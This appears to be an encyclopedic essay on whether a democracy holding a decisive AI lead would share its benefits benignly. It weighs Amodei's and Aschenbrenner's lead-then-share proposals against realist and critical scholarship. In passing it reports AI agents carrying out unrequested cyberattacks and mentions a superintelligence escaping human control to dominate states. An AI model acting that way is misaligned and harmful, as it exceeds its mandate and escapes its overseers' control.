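# Would a Dominant Democracy Use AI Power Benignly? Realist and Critical Objections

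## What is the claim that a leading democracy would use AI power benignly?

A lead-then-share strategy is a plan to gain a decisive lead in artificial intelligence and then offer other countries benefits and a settlement on the leader's terms. Since 2024, several people in and around the leading American AI companies have proposed versions in which the United States and its democratic allies lead. These proponents assume that a democracy with that much power would use it for the good of other countries as well as its own. International relations scholars call this assumption benevolent hegemony and have argued about it since the end of the Cold War.

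Scholars usually define hegemony as leadership of the international system by one state strong enough to make and uphold the system's main rules. Writers who follow the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci add that other states must largely consent to this leadership. Primacy is a state's clear superiority in power over every other state, whether or not it uses that power to make rules for others. Unipolarity is a distribution of power in which the system has only one great power. Most scholars apply the term to the years after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

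AI strategists often have in mind a stronger form of dominance called a decisive strategic advantage, which is superiority so great that its holder can secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals and keep that position. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a belief, common among American policymakers and think tanks, that whoever first builds something like AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as people across most intellectual work) wins the contest outright. The United States had no such advantage in the 1990s. Russia kept enough nuclear weapons to destroy American cities, and allies sometimes refused American requests. The historical record therefore concerns a weaker form of dominance than some AI plans envisage, which limits what either side can prove from it.

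### The proposals, 2024 to 2026

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave the best-known version of this claim in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called his plan an "entente strategy", after a then-forthcoming paper from RAND, an American policy research institute. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear, perhaps temporary, advantage in powerful AI by securing its own supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

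The coalition would then use AI to gain "robust military superiority" (the stick, in Amodei's terms) while offering a growing circle of countries a share in the benefits of powerful AI (the carrot) in exchange for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. He compared this to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower announced in 1953, under which the United States offered other countries civilian nuclear technology while keeping its weapons. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, and would eventually do better to stop competing and accept the same bargain. Amodei hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently on top. He presented all this as his current guess and warned that it would take extraordinarily wise decisions about the balance of carrot and stick.

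Amodei's essay treats the sharing of AI's benefits in two different ways, which matters for judging whether the plan is benign. In the chapter on poverty, sharing is a duty. He would regard it as a terrible moral failure if AI enriched the developed world and did little for the rest, and he thinks perhaps half of the AI-driven health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. In the chapter on geopolitics, the benefits are a bargaining chip. To use a medicine as an inducement, the coalition must be ready to withhold it, which conflicts with a duty to share it with everyone. Amodei does not say which benefits the coalition would owe to everyone and which it could use to bargain.

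The plan also aims to influence politics inside other countries. Amodei wanted democracies to use superior AI to open information channels that autocracies could not block, and he expected this to tilt the world gradually towards democracy. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* identifies this as the new element in his thinking. Dissidents in an autocracy might well call it benign, but their government would call it a campaign for regime change.

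Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already published a similar plan in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a lead of even a year or two in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could be militarily decisive. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he argued, it should offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept common safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He too invoked Atoms for Peace. His stated terms are milder than Amodei's because they leave foreign governments alone, but they require even more trust, since the other side would receive the offer after losing the means to enforce it.

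The emphasis had shifted by May 2026, when Anthropic's *2028* (2026) set out two scenarios, one with a commanding American lead and the other with a close race against a Chinese ecosystem under Communist Party control. Anthropic estimated that the United States was already at least several months ahead. It argued that tighter chip controls and action against distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. With that lead, democracies would set the rules and norms for AI, obtain "favorable terms" from authoritarian states, and negotiate with Beijing about safety from a position of strength.

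The carrot offered to other countries is now mostly trade. In the good scenario, the world economy depends on American AI, growth rises at home and abroad, and other governments find the United States a more attractive partner. Anthropic urged Washington to promote exports of American AI, partly because locking in American infrastructure now would deny Chinese firms a foothold later. Buyers may gain a great deal, but this differs from the distribution of benefits that Amodei described in 2024, and Anthropic would be one of the sellers. The company also rejected the idea that one side will reach a point where it has won for good, so its stated goal falls short of a decisive strategic advantage, although it does describe an overwhelming American lead that keeps growing.

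In September, Amodei (2026) gave the lead another purpose, which was to allow time for safety work. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that this work can catch up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of AI agents had recently carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Democracies could slow down only as far as their lead allowed, according to the passages that the journalist Shultz (2026) quotes and attacks in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. On this reasoning, a country nine months ahead could slow down by at most nine months. If American firms gave up more than their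 lead, Amodei feared, Chinese projects would pull ahead and could come to dominate democracies militarily.

Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), was mainly about domestic legislation. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, and insisted that authoritarian states must not build the technology first. He wanted the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for AI incidents. Little of the essay is about China, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises that part as arguing that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

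The strategy stayed almost the same over two years, which was to keep chips from China and stay ahead, but its purpose changed. In 2024 the lead was meant to bring about a lasting democratic settlement with benefits for those who joined. In the autumn of 2026 Amodei valued it above all as time to make AI safe. Others combine the aims. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for a longer American lead both to buy time and to give Washington more leverage in negotiations. The shift makes the strategy less grandiose and perhaps easier to defend, but it leaves open what the leader does with the lead afterwards, a question the later proposals address less fully than the first one did.

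### Benevolent hegemony in the 1990s

The argument for trusting a dominant America is a generation older than these plans. William Kristol and Robert Kagan, two conservative foreign-policy writers, made it in their 1996 *Foreign Affairs* article "Toward a Neo-Reaganite Foreign Policy". With the Soviet Union gone, they wrote, the United States should aim at "benevolent global hegemony". It should preserve and extend its predominance, pay for a larger military, and promote its principles abroad.

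Two years later Kagan (1998), in *The Benevolent Empire*, defended the benevolent part. His argument, which critics often get wrong, was that Americans are as self-interested as anyone, but that since the Second World War they had come to believe that their own prosperity and safety depended on those of others. That belief produced an "enlightened self-interest" whose results came close to generosity. As evidence, he cited how the United States had rebuilt Europe and Japan into economic competitors, put its own cities at risk of nuclear attack to protect allies, and supplied more than 90 percent of the forces that drove Iraq out of Kuwait, though far less than 90 percent of the interests at stake were American. It also gave way to its allies so often in the early Cold War that some historians think the British managed the Americans. Kagan attributed this to habits of compromise formed in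 a democracy.

He then argued that France, China, Germany, Japan or Russia would handle such power no better, and that a balance among several great powers would bring back the wars of earlier centuries. He noted that the governments calling for a more equal distribution of power were cutting their defence budgets, and concluded that they did not really want it.

This is a serious argument, and the acts he lists did take place. But nearly all the beneficiaries were allies or countries that the United States had chosen to defend, so the list can't show how it treats a state that stands in its way. Kagan also thought that effective cooperation starts when the strongest power decides to act and then asks its partners to join, which is the same order as in lead-then-share. He conceded that the Soviet Union had "disciplined Americans" by making them see that a generous foreign policy served them,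 and that this discipline had gone. That concession matters more for AI than it did for his own case. He worried that Americans would tire of leading without that discipline, though a pessimist could worry that they would keep leading and become less generous. Either way, if a rival helped to keep American power benign, a plan to put the United States beyond the reach of rivals removes one cause of the good behaviour it relies on.

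### Four premises

The claim that a leading democracy would use AI power benignly contains at least four separate premises:

1. The leader's aims are benign to begin with.
2. They stay benign once it dominates.
3. It does in fact share the benefits.
4. Other states believe, in advance, that it will.

Critics tend to attack only one of these, so they can seem to talk past the strategy's defenders and each other.

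Critical scholars challenge the leading democracy's aims. Gramscians see talk of "democratic AI" as one way a leading state wins consent to its own advantage. Others argue that Western governments apply the "rules-based order", the rules they say should govern states, to their enemies but not to themselves. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, argues bluntly that Amodei sorts the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, then hands the power to an American government whose recent conduct abroad does not fit the label of a good democracy.

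Realists can accept that a leading democracy has good intentions, but they doubt those intentions would survive dominance. Their theories hold that states without a government above them must look to their own power and security, so they expect a state's behaviour to follow its position more than its ideals. Defenders answer, with Kagan, that a democracy carries its domestic habits into its foreign policy. Amodei himself is less sure than his 2024 essay suggests. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it is "deeply unclear" whether humanity's social and political systems are mature enough to wield the power that AI will bring.

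Whether the leader shares is a matter of record more than of character. Historians ask who actually gained from the liberal international order, the institutions and practices built after 1945 under American leadership. Students of weaponised interdependence look at how states use their control of central points in global networks to watch others or cut them off. The AI plans give such critics something to work with, because every one of them starts by denying a key resource to somebody. (The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, reports that some people privately call the entente "hegemony", but his own case against it rests mainly on the danger that nobody could control the AI.)

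The premise about belief can fail even if the other three are true. Its critics include scholars who study what rivals learned from earlier American promises, and scholars of credible commitment. A commitment is credible when others believe it because the promiser will still have an interest in keeping it or will be unable to break it. If this premise fails, the result could be dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think its chance to act is running out. He cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan, or disrupt the American effort, before the advantage became durable.

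The early signs are mixed. China's commerce ministry rejected Amodei's September essay within two days, as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Opinion outside government seems less settled. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2026) found that Chinese technologists and policy experts were sceptical of a slowdown, much as Americans were, but did not reject it outright. This evidence concerns a slowdown, and bears only indirectly on whether anyone in China would trust a dominant America.

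Defenders reply to all of these critics that some state will lead in AI whatever anyone prefers, so the only real choice is which one. They argue that an authoritarian state would use the power for repression at home and coercion abroad with fewer restraints, so a democratic lead is better even with its faults.

Even if that is right, it only ranks two possible leaders, and the worse the second one is, the less the first has to do to come out ahead. A dominant America could break most of its promises to share and still be preferable to a dominant Chinese Communist Party. The comparison is also mainly about the leaders' aims and the restraints on them. It gives a government in Brazil or Indonesia no reason to expect a share of the benefits, and gives Beijing no reason to believe in American restraint. Kagan seems to have seen the difference, because he asked "compared with whom?" but also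 offered separate evidence that American leadership had been good for much of the world, which is the kind of evidence a claim of benign use needs.

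## Why do realists expect a dominant state to serve itself?

The realist argument is about a dominant state's position rather than its character, so it would apply equally to Canada if Canada had the lead.

### The argument from anarchy

Realists start from anarchy, which in this field means only that no authority stands above states. Nobody can make a great power honour a treaty the way a court can make a company honour a contract, and no police force will help a country that trusted the wrong neighbour.

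One government cannot observe what another intends, and friendly intentions may change with the next leader or crisis. Kenneth Waltz, the American theorist who gave modern realism its standard form, wrote in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that without an external authority, a state cannot be sure that "today's friend will not be tomorrow's ...".

So each state has to provide for its own security, and the best way to do that is to be stronger than anyone who might turn hostile. A state with an advantage always has a reason to use it and keep it, because the state cannot know who its future enemies will be. If it gave the advantage away, it would have to rely on the gratitude of future foreign governments.

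A self-serving state can still do other countries a great deal of good where their interests coincide with its own. But realists expect it to put its own interests first when the two conflict, and to decide for itself whether they do.

Even a state that wants only to be safe can frighten others, because the steps it takes to protect itself make them less safe and prompt them to respond. Realists call this the security dilemma. Waltz quotes Immanuel Kant for an extreme version, in which a powerful neighbour injures a weaker country merely by being powerful. AI probably makes the dilemma worse. As Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, inspectors can count planes and missiles but cannot easily count AI, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. Two governments may therefore disagree about who is ahead, and each may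 fear the worst.

Advocates of a race to superintelligence usually give a defensive reason for it. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025), these advocates argue that the United States must get there first so that an adversary does not, and they disclaim any pursuit of expansion or hegemony. They may well be sincere, but a defensive motive only explains why a state would seek the lead. The motive no longer applies once the state has the lead and the threat has gone, which is when the state would have to keep its promise to share.

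### Where Waltz, Mearsheimer and Layne disagree

Waltz saw unbalanced power itself as a danger, "whoever wields it". He granted that the United States acted with benign intent and saw itself as working for peace, justice and well-being. But he worried that the powerful define those words to their own liking, while other countries may want something else. America's founders had warned against power without checks and balances at home, and he saw no reason to think it safer abroad.

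Waltz also argued that a dominant state's policy becomes capricious when it no longer faces a serious threat. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union kept American policy constant, and allies could count on protection because protecting them seemed to serve American security. His example of what followed was Bosnia, where the United States failed to respond to the genocidal war until Senator Robert Dole moved to make it an issue in a presidential election. It then acted to maintain its leadership in Europe rather than for its own security. The case is better evidence that unchecked power is unreliable than that it does harm, since the intervention helped to end the war but nobody in Sarajevo in 1993 could have known whether help would come.

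Waltz offers weaker evidence for the harsher claim that unchecked power leads to misuse. He cites a century of American behaviour in Central America, where he found that the United States showed little self-restraint without a countervailing power. This is relevant, but the United States was not the world's only great power for most of that century. He also cites Ted Robert Gurr, who examined 336 polities and concluded that imperial decay comes mainly from a misuse of power that follows inevitably from its concentration. But Gurr was explaining why empires decline, not how often dominant states mistreat others.

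John Mearsheimer's theory, offensive realism, starts from similar premises but concludes that a great power should gain as much power as it can, because a state with no equal is the safest. According to an essay on E-International Relations, he assumes that the international system is anarchic, that great powers can all attack one another, that nobody can be certain of another state's intentions, and that states want to survive. He also assumes that states are rational, which Waltz did not, as Mearsheimer (2009) discusses in *Reckless States and Realism*. Defensive realists reply that grabbing for power usually provokes resistance and leaves a state worse off.

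The two schools therefore give different advice to a state that has a chance of hegemony. Offensive realists, as Russia Matters summarises their position, would tell it to take the chance if it can get away with it, and Mearsheimer does not necessarily oppose American primacy itself. This makes him an awkward ally for critics of lead-then-share, since his theory seems to imply that Washington should seek the AI lead and that everyone else should disbelieve what it says about sharing it.

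Defensive realism is only somewhat more comforting. Taliaferro explains in *Security Seeking under Anarchy* that, in this theory, the international system rewards expansion only under certain conditions, including the balance between attack and defence. AI might create those conditions. Rendall and colleagues report warnings that it could favour attackers, for instance by locating an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon argues, however, that countermeasures could prevent AI from finding them. If the warnings are right, even a defensive realist would expect the leading state to use its advantage to expand.

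Mearsheimer disagrees with Waltz most sharply over liberal ideals. His 2018 book *The Great Delusion* attacks what he calls liberal hegemony, a strategy "to turn as many countries as possible into liberal democracies", as quoted in Law & Liberty's review *Structural Realism Has No Clothes*. A liberal state can follow its beliefs when no strong rival forces it to attend to the balance of power, and if it believes that everyone has the same rights, it can find a reason to intervene almost anywhere. In *Bound to Fail* (2019), Mearsheimer argued that the order America built on these beliefs was bound to collapse because its excesses provoked a nationalist backlash. In *Realism and Restraint* (2019), he called liberal democracy the best political order but said that liberalism was a source of endless trouble when applied abroad.

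If Mearsheimer is right, democratic ideals make a dominant state more likely to interfere in other countries, the opposite of what defenders of a democratic AI lead assume. Amodei's 2024 plan to get information past autocratic censors fits the description of liberal hegemony fairly well. Mearsheimer argues that nationalism defeated earlier attempts at liberal hegemony, but a targeted government might reasonably fear that superior AI would make the next attempt succeed.

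Liberalism probably explains less of American intervention than Mearsheimer claims. The National Interest's *John Mearsheimer and the Future of the Damaged Liberal Dream* calls it peculiar that he attributes thirty years of American wars to a creed. American interventions also predate unipolarity, and some violated liberal principles. Waltz recalls that the United States undermined Salvador Allende, Chile's elected president, because American leaders thought his government was taking a wrong turn. Waltz also made a milder version of Mearsheimer's point, observing that citizens of democracies tend to think their countries are good simply because they are democratic, whatever they do, and that this makes crusades easier to start.

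In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), Christopher Layne attributed a dominant state's self-serving behavior to the strategy of primacy. He argued that the United States had worked since the early 1940s to create a unipolar world, and that successive administrations after 1991 made it policy to prevent new great powers from emerging. Under the 2002 National Security Strategy, other states were to have no hope of "surpassing, or equaling" American power. Layne argued that a hegemon must keep suppressing actual and potential rivals to preserve its position, which requires it to keep expanding. He quoted the Athenian leader Alcibiades, who warned his city that it would risk being ruled by others if it stopped ruling them.

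This argument seems to fit AI better than it fitted the 1990s. A rival army takes decades to build, but the lead in Anthropic's 2026 proposal is only 12 to 24 months, so the leading state would have to defend it constantly against every foreign laboratory that came close. Even while planning to share, it would have to keep trying to stop others from catching up. Layne did not think hegemons were bound to act this way, however, since he urged the United States to adopt a strategy of self-restraint.

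### Walt on how American conduct changed

In *The Predatory Hegemon*, Stephen Walt (2026), a realist at Harvard, tries to explain when American leadership was benign and why it stopped being so. He divides the past 80 years into three periods. During the Cold War, the United States was a benevolent hegemon towards its close allies in Europe and Asia, because American leaders believed that the allies' well-being was essential to containing the Soviet Union. Washington helped them to recover economically, mostly followed the rules it had made, and gave weaker states a voice in decisions. It could still be harsh, as President Eisenhower was when Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt in 1956, and as President Nixon was when he took the dollar off gold in 1971.

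In the unipolar years the United States became "careless and willful". It paid little attention to what other states wanted and launched costly crusades in Afghanistan and Iraq. But American officials still believed that a liberal order would be good for the world as well as for them, and Walt thinks they were malevolent toward acknowledged adversaries but not toward partners.

Walt thinks the United States has become a predatory hegemon under President Trump, above all in his second term. He defines this as a dominant power that tries to gain more than the other side from every transaction, with allies as much as with enemies. It prefers a deal in which it gains and its partner loses to one in which both gain but the partner gains more, even if the second deal would make it richer. A benign hegemon, by contrast, puts unfair burdens on allies only when it must, because it believes their prosperity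 adds to its own.

Walt's evidence is mostly about trade and territory. Trump put a 40 percent tariff on Brazil in a failed attempt to win a pardon for its former president Jair Bolsonaro, threatened punitive tariffs on European states that opposed an American annexation of Greenland, and used doubts about military protection to extract economic concessions. European leaders accepted a one-sided trade deal in July 2025, hoping to keep American support for Ukraine. In Walt's one example involving AI, influential figures in the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere bought billions of dollars of tokens from the Trump family's cryptocurrency business around the time the Emirates secured special access to advanced chips. Walt points to the timing, which does not prove that the chip access was given in exchange for the purchases.

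The account supports half of the realist argument. America treated its allies well when it needed them, as Waltz would expect, and grew careless when the need passed. Kagan, from the other side of the debate, had also noticed that needing allies restrained America. But America behaved worst when it had a rival of comparable strength, which a theory about unchecked power does not explain. By Walt's own description, the world of 2026 has several great powers, and China is an economic and military peer of the United States. He calls predation exactly the wrong way to act in such a world, and attributes it to Trump's transactional view of all relationships and a second-term staff chosen for loyalty. More experienced advisers had held Trump back in his first term. The international structure does not explain Trump's views or the change in his staff.

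Walt also argues that predation will fail, for two reasons that matter more for AI than his history does. First, other countries can turn to rival powers. After Trump raised the tariff on Indian goods to 50 percent, Prime Minister Modi flew to China for a summit with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Second, a predatory state has to police separate bargains with nearly 200 countries, and some will cheat, as China did when it never bought all the American exports it had promised in 2020. Both reasons depend on limits that a decisive AI lead might remove. If no other country could supply comparable AI, weaker states would have no alternative, and a state with far better AI could presumably check compliance far more easily, so predation might succeed for a long time.

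### From anarchy to hierarchy

Maurizio Tinnirello examined AI and global hegemony in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* (2019), well before the current plans. He noted that many people, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, were calling for AI that would benefit mankind. Bostrom's "common good principle" is that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. Tinnirello contrasted these hopes with the strong likelihood that AI would be used in war. To an offensive realist, Bostrom's principle is obviously weak because nobody can enforce it under anarchy.

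Rendall and colleagues also credit Tinnirello with the point that a state that achieved a decisive advantage through superintelligence could replace international anarchy with a hierarchy, with itself at the top. They add that a superintelligence outside human control might take that place instead. This would be a larger change than any earlier technology has brought. Waltz considered nuclear weapons the greatest change in modern history in how states fight and protect themselves, yet they left anarchy intact because no state used them to rule the rest. Unipolarity after 1991 left it intact too. Layne cites Mearsheimer for the view that a system with a true hegemon stops being anarchic, but adds, following the political scientist Robert Gilpin, that this is a matter of degree. The United States reduced anarchy in Western Europe after 1945 but did not come close to abolishing it worldwide.

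Realists rarely discuss a problem that hierarchy poses for their theory. They explain selfish conduct by fear, arguing that states take what they can because others might attack them. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would have little left to fear, so one could argue that it could then be generous. Aschenbrenner had something close to this in mind when he proposed that America offer its terms once it was clearly going to win.

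One answer comes from Robert Jervis, whose work Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009) introduce in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*. He argued that a leading state's interests and fears both tend to grow with its power. It has more to lose, notices more distant threats, and worries more about the future if it likes the present. Jervis therefore thought a sole great power was likely to try to remake the world, even though it was already the most powerful state in it. After September 2001, many Americans came to believe that the world had to be transformed.

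The other answer applies even if the dominant state has nothing to fear. Outside pressure then no longer explains what the state does, so its behaviour depends on what the people in charge want. Rendall and colleagues expect states and their leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests, and they warn that an American monopoly could empower a dictator inside the United States as well. They also object that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would care about an international safety regime. The Trump administration has declared that it seeks "global AI dominance" and, in their judgement, has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned.

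The hierarchy would also differ from a well-run democracy, whose citizens mostly do not fear their far more powerful government because they can vote, sue and organise against it. Foreigners under a dominant state would lack those protections unless that state chose to create them. Whether it could bind itself to them is a separate question about institutions and commitment.

### When a self-interested leader still provides for others

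Defenders' best reply is hegemonic stability theory, because they can use it while granting that the leader is selfish. The economist Charles Kindleberger laid the theory's foundations in his 1973 book *The World in Depression*. He argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep partly because Britain was no longer able to stabilise the world economy and the United States was unwilling to do so.

The theory concerns public goods, which many countries can enjoy without paying the full cost. Each country is tempted to let others pay, so nobody may pay at all. A dominant state can solve this because it receives so much of the benefit itself. Suppose a worldwide system for detecting new pandemics costs 10 and brings benefits of 100. A country that receives 5 of those benefits will not pay for the system alone, but one that receives 30 will, because it still comes out 20 ahead. In general, self-interest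 is enough to make the leader pay if *sB* > *C*, where *B* is the total benefit, *s* is the leader's share of it and *C* is the cost.

The post-war United States fits the theory fairly well. Ikenberry and colleagues describe how it kept its market open to others as a last resort, let the world use its currency for trade and reserves, and bore a disproportionate share of the cost of defending its allies. A distant hegemon can also be useful to neighbours who distrust each other, and some governments still wanted American leadership after the Soviet threat had gone. Waltz quotes a European diplomat who could accept leadership from the United States but not from any European country, and concedes that American leadership was holding down rivalry within Europe.

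Ikenberry and colleagues then ask how a leader with no equal would behave, and find that the theory allows two opposite answers. A sole great power might provide more, because it has more resources and can shape the whole world. Or it might pursue narrower interests and push the costs of adjustment on to others, because nobody threatens it and few can constrain it. Michael Mastanduno, one of the three, concluded from his study of the world economy that such a power does both, maintaining the system while exploiting its privileged place in it.

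Some of the benefits that a leader in AI could provide are public. If it prevents an engineered pandemic or a runaway AI system, it protects everyone, because it can hardly protect itself alone. The theory gives good reason to expect a dominant America to provide that kind of safety, if its government recognises the danger. But most of what the AI plans promise to share is not public, because others can be excluded from it. A company can switch off a customer's access to a model, and a government can refuse a licence for chips or put conditions on the supply of a drug. The formula gives a leader no reason to give away what it can sell or withhold.

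A dominant state might still share those things because it gains when its partners prosper. This motive was strong in the Cold War, when the United States wanted rich allies with capable armies. It would also hold in the scenario Anthropic sketched in 2026, where American firms sell AI to the world and need customers who can pay. It becomes doubtful for a country with a decisive strategic advantage. If AI could do most of the work and supply most of the military power, the leader would have much less use for foreign workers, markets or bases. Hegemonic stability theory therefore supports a modest lead better than an overwhelming one, which is a problem for any plan that relies on an overwhelming lead to make sharing safe.

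Optimists can answer that *C* would fall as well. If AI makes medicines and expertise very cheap, even slight concern for other people would be reason enough to share them. This makes it unlikely that a rich leader would leave poor countries with nothing, but it can still attach demanding conditions to what it shares. Amodei's 2024 plan already treated benefits as something to exchange for political support, and Walt's predatory hegemon would care less about what a gift cost than about how much its recipient gained. Jervis adds that a sole great power has wide discretion over which goods it provides, so weaker states are likely to see its efforts as a hypocritical cover for its own interests.

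Public goods do not always need a single leader. Waltz argued that the United States and the Soviet Union, though adversaries, cooperated to stop the spread of nuclear weapons because both wanted a stable system. If the main public good is limits on dangerous AI, two rivals might supply it, and dominance would need a different justification.

### What realism cannot explain

Realism treats great powers alike, which limits how critics can use it. Waltz's warning about unbalanced power applies to any state that holds it, so a realist who rejects the promise of a benign American lead has no basis for trusting a Chinese one. Someone in Washington could accept the whole argument and conclude that the United States should secure the lead first, while Indonesia or Brazil would have reason to distrust both powers.

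A harder problem for realists is that American conduct has varied more than America's position in the world. Ikenberry and colleagues asked how far American policy after 2001 came from the structure of world power and how far from the Bush administration's own provocative strategies. Walt's contrast between Trump's two terms is a starker case, because the president was the same and the distribution of power was much the same. In *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism* (2025), Slenzok criticises realists of Waltz's school for treating each state as a single actor and leaving its internal workings out of the theory. Waltz himself accepted that his theory dealt with the pressures on states and could not predict how they would respond. That helps explain why he and Layne wrongly predicted that other great powers would soon rise to balance the United States.

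Some realists, such as Taliaferro, deal with this by adding domestic politics to the theory. The addition makes realism more accurate, but realists can then no longer claim that position alone will make a dominant state selfish. Defenders can also argue that if domestic politics matter, a democracy might behave better with a decisive lead than an autocracy would.

But the same variation makes the promise to share less secure. The administration that wins the lead may sincerely intend to share, but the successors who inherit that lead may not feel bound by the promise, and people abroad cannot vote them out.

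## Was the postwar liberal order ever what its defenders say?

Defenders of a democratic AI lead point to a major precedent. In 1945 the United States was by far the richest country in the world and the only one with atomic bombs, yet it protected its allies and rebuilt its defeated enemies, as Kagan stressed. They argue that if it shared its advantages then, it could share an advantage in AI.

Writers often conflate three disputes about this precedent, though a critic can be right about any one of them and wrong about the others. The disputes are whether a liberal order existed, whether it caused the period's peace and prosperity, and whether it reached beyond the West.

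### Ikenberry's account

G. John Ikenberry, a political scientist at Princeton, is the order's best-known academic defender. In *The end of liberal international order?* (2018), he describes an order that the United States and its partners built around open trade, permanent institutions, security cooperation and solidarity among democracies.

American self-interest played a large part in the postwar liberal order. During the war, American planners asked how big a market their country would need to remain a great power, and concluded that the worst outcome would be hostile powers closing off Europe, Asia and the Middle East. They promoted open but managed trade, so that governments could still protect jobs and keep their economies stable. The new institutions gave governments a place to keep bargaining and tied the United States to its partners closely enough to ease fears that it would dominate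 or abandon them.

Other countries joined because members were safer and richer than outsiders. "Inside, it was warm; outside, it was cold," Ikenberry writes. Members accepted American leadership, as long as it stayed within limits, in exchange for protection and access to markets. He says the United States provided public goods, "or at least 'club goods'", benefits that members share but can keep from everyone else. Most of what the AI plans promise to share would also be club goods.

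In Ikenberry's account, the order began in the western half of the Cold War system, where the accepted role of American power was to balance Soviet power. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the order spread, American power was less constrained, and people began to ask what would restrain it. He traces the order's present troubles to this successful expansion, which brought many very different states into bargains originally made among a small group of like-minded countries.

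### Did a liberal order exist?

The historian Marc Trachtenberg's *The Rules-Based International Order* (2025) finds that wartime documents on what American leaders meant to build don't match Ikenberry's account well. President Roosevelt wanted the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China to act as "Four Policemen" and disarm every other country, even France. In May 1942 he told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that the four could blockade a country that threatened the peace, and bomb it if it still resisted. According to The Ideas Letter's *Power without Ideology*, Roosevelt in effect promised at the Yalta conference in 1945 that American troops would leave Europe within two years of Germany's surrender. That July, President Truman was content to leave Eastern Europe under Soviet control.

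Roosevelt planned a committee of great powers, including Stalin's Soviet Union, rather than a club of democracies. Ikenberry knows this history, and in his later books he describes the building of the order as a "rolling" process. People can build something they did not plan, so the wartime documents do not show that the order was imaginary, but they are relevant to why it took the form it did. The Bretton Woods agreements, which set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, date from 1944, but the Marshall Plan and NATO came only after the alliance with Moscow had broken down.

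The rest of the evidence concerns how the United States behaved once the order was in place. Patrick Porter, a scholar of international security, examined this in *A World Imagined*, a 2018 paper for the Cato Institute, and in his 2020 book *The False Promise of Liberal Order*. He argues that coercion and exemption were part of how the order worked, rather than occasional American misbehavior, because a state that tries to impose order on a world full of opponents has to act outside the rules it makes for others.

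Many of his examples involve allies. During the Suez crisis of 1956, President Eisenhower told Britain that it would get no loans without a ceasefire, while American warships harassed the British fleet. The CIA funded anti-communist parties and forged documents to influence Italy's 1948 election. In 1973 and 1974, President Nixon and Henry Kissinger suspended intelligence and nuclear cooperation with Britain to punish it in a diplomatic dispute. By threatening to abandon West Germany, Japan and Taiwan, Washington also made them cancel their nuclear programmes. Outside its alliances, it backed the overthrow of governments in Iran, Guatemala, Chile and elsewhere.

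At Suez the United States used brutal pressure to make its allies abandon an invasion, so a defender of the order could count the episode as enforcement of the rule against aggression. The coup in Iran is much harder to excuse, because there the United States violated the principle of self-determination that it claimed to promote. Porter thinks American leaders sincerely believed in a liberal peace and believed that it required such methods. If he is right, a leader's sincerity does little to protect people who stand in the way of the leader's goals.

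One reply is that hypocrisy requires real rules. A government hides a coup, or invents a legal excuse for a war, only if it expects others to hold it to a standard, and critics at home can use the same standard against it. Deudney and Ikenberry, in *Liberal World* (2018), come close to this reply in arguing that liberals led the efforts to end the West's own imperialism, slavery and racism. Porter concedes that states may have followed rules more than in earlier eras, though he denies that the major powers based their conduct on them. The reply shows that the rules were real enough to embarrass the United States, but they did not reliably stop it, and a country outside an AI coalition would need rules that could reliably stop the coalition's members.

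Deudney and Ikenberry also point out that much of the order never depended on liberalism, because most of its institutions serve sovereign states of any kind. The Soviet Union and the United States worked together through the World Health Organization to eradicate smallpox, and they signed a series of arms control agreements. These examples are good evidence that international rules can exist and save lives. But like the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons that Waltz cited, they came from cooperation between two rivals, neither of which dominated the other.

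### Did it cause the long peace and the prosperity?

Defenders often credit the order with the "long peace", the absence of war between great powers since 1945. In *The Myth of the Liberal Order*, a 2018 *Foreign Affairs* article, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison instead attributed the peace to a dangerous balance of power between the United States and the Soviet Union, and then to a brief period of American dominance. He also argued that Americans had engaged with the world to preserve liberal democracy at home, not to build an order abroad. Even Lissner (2018), replying to him, called the article a useful corrective.

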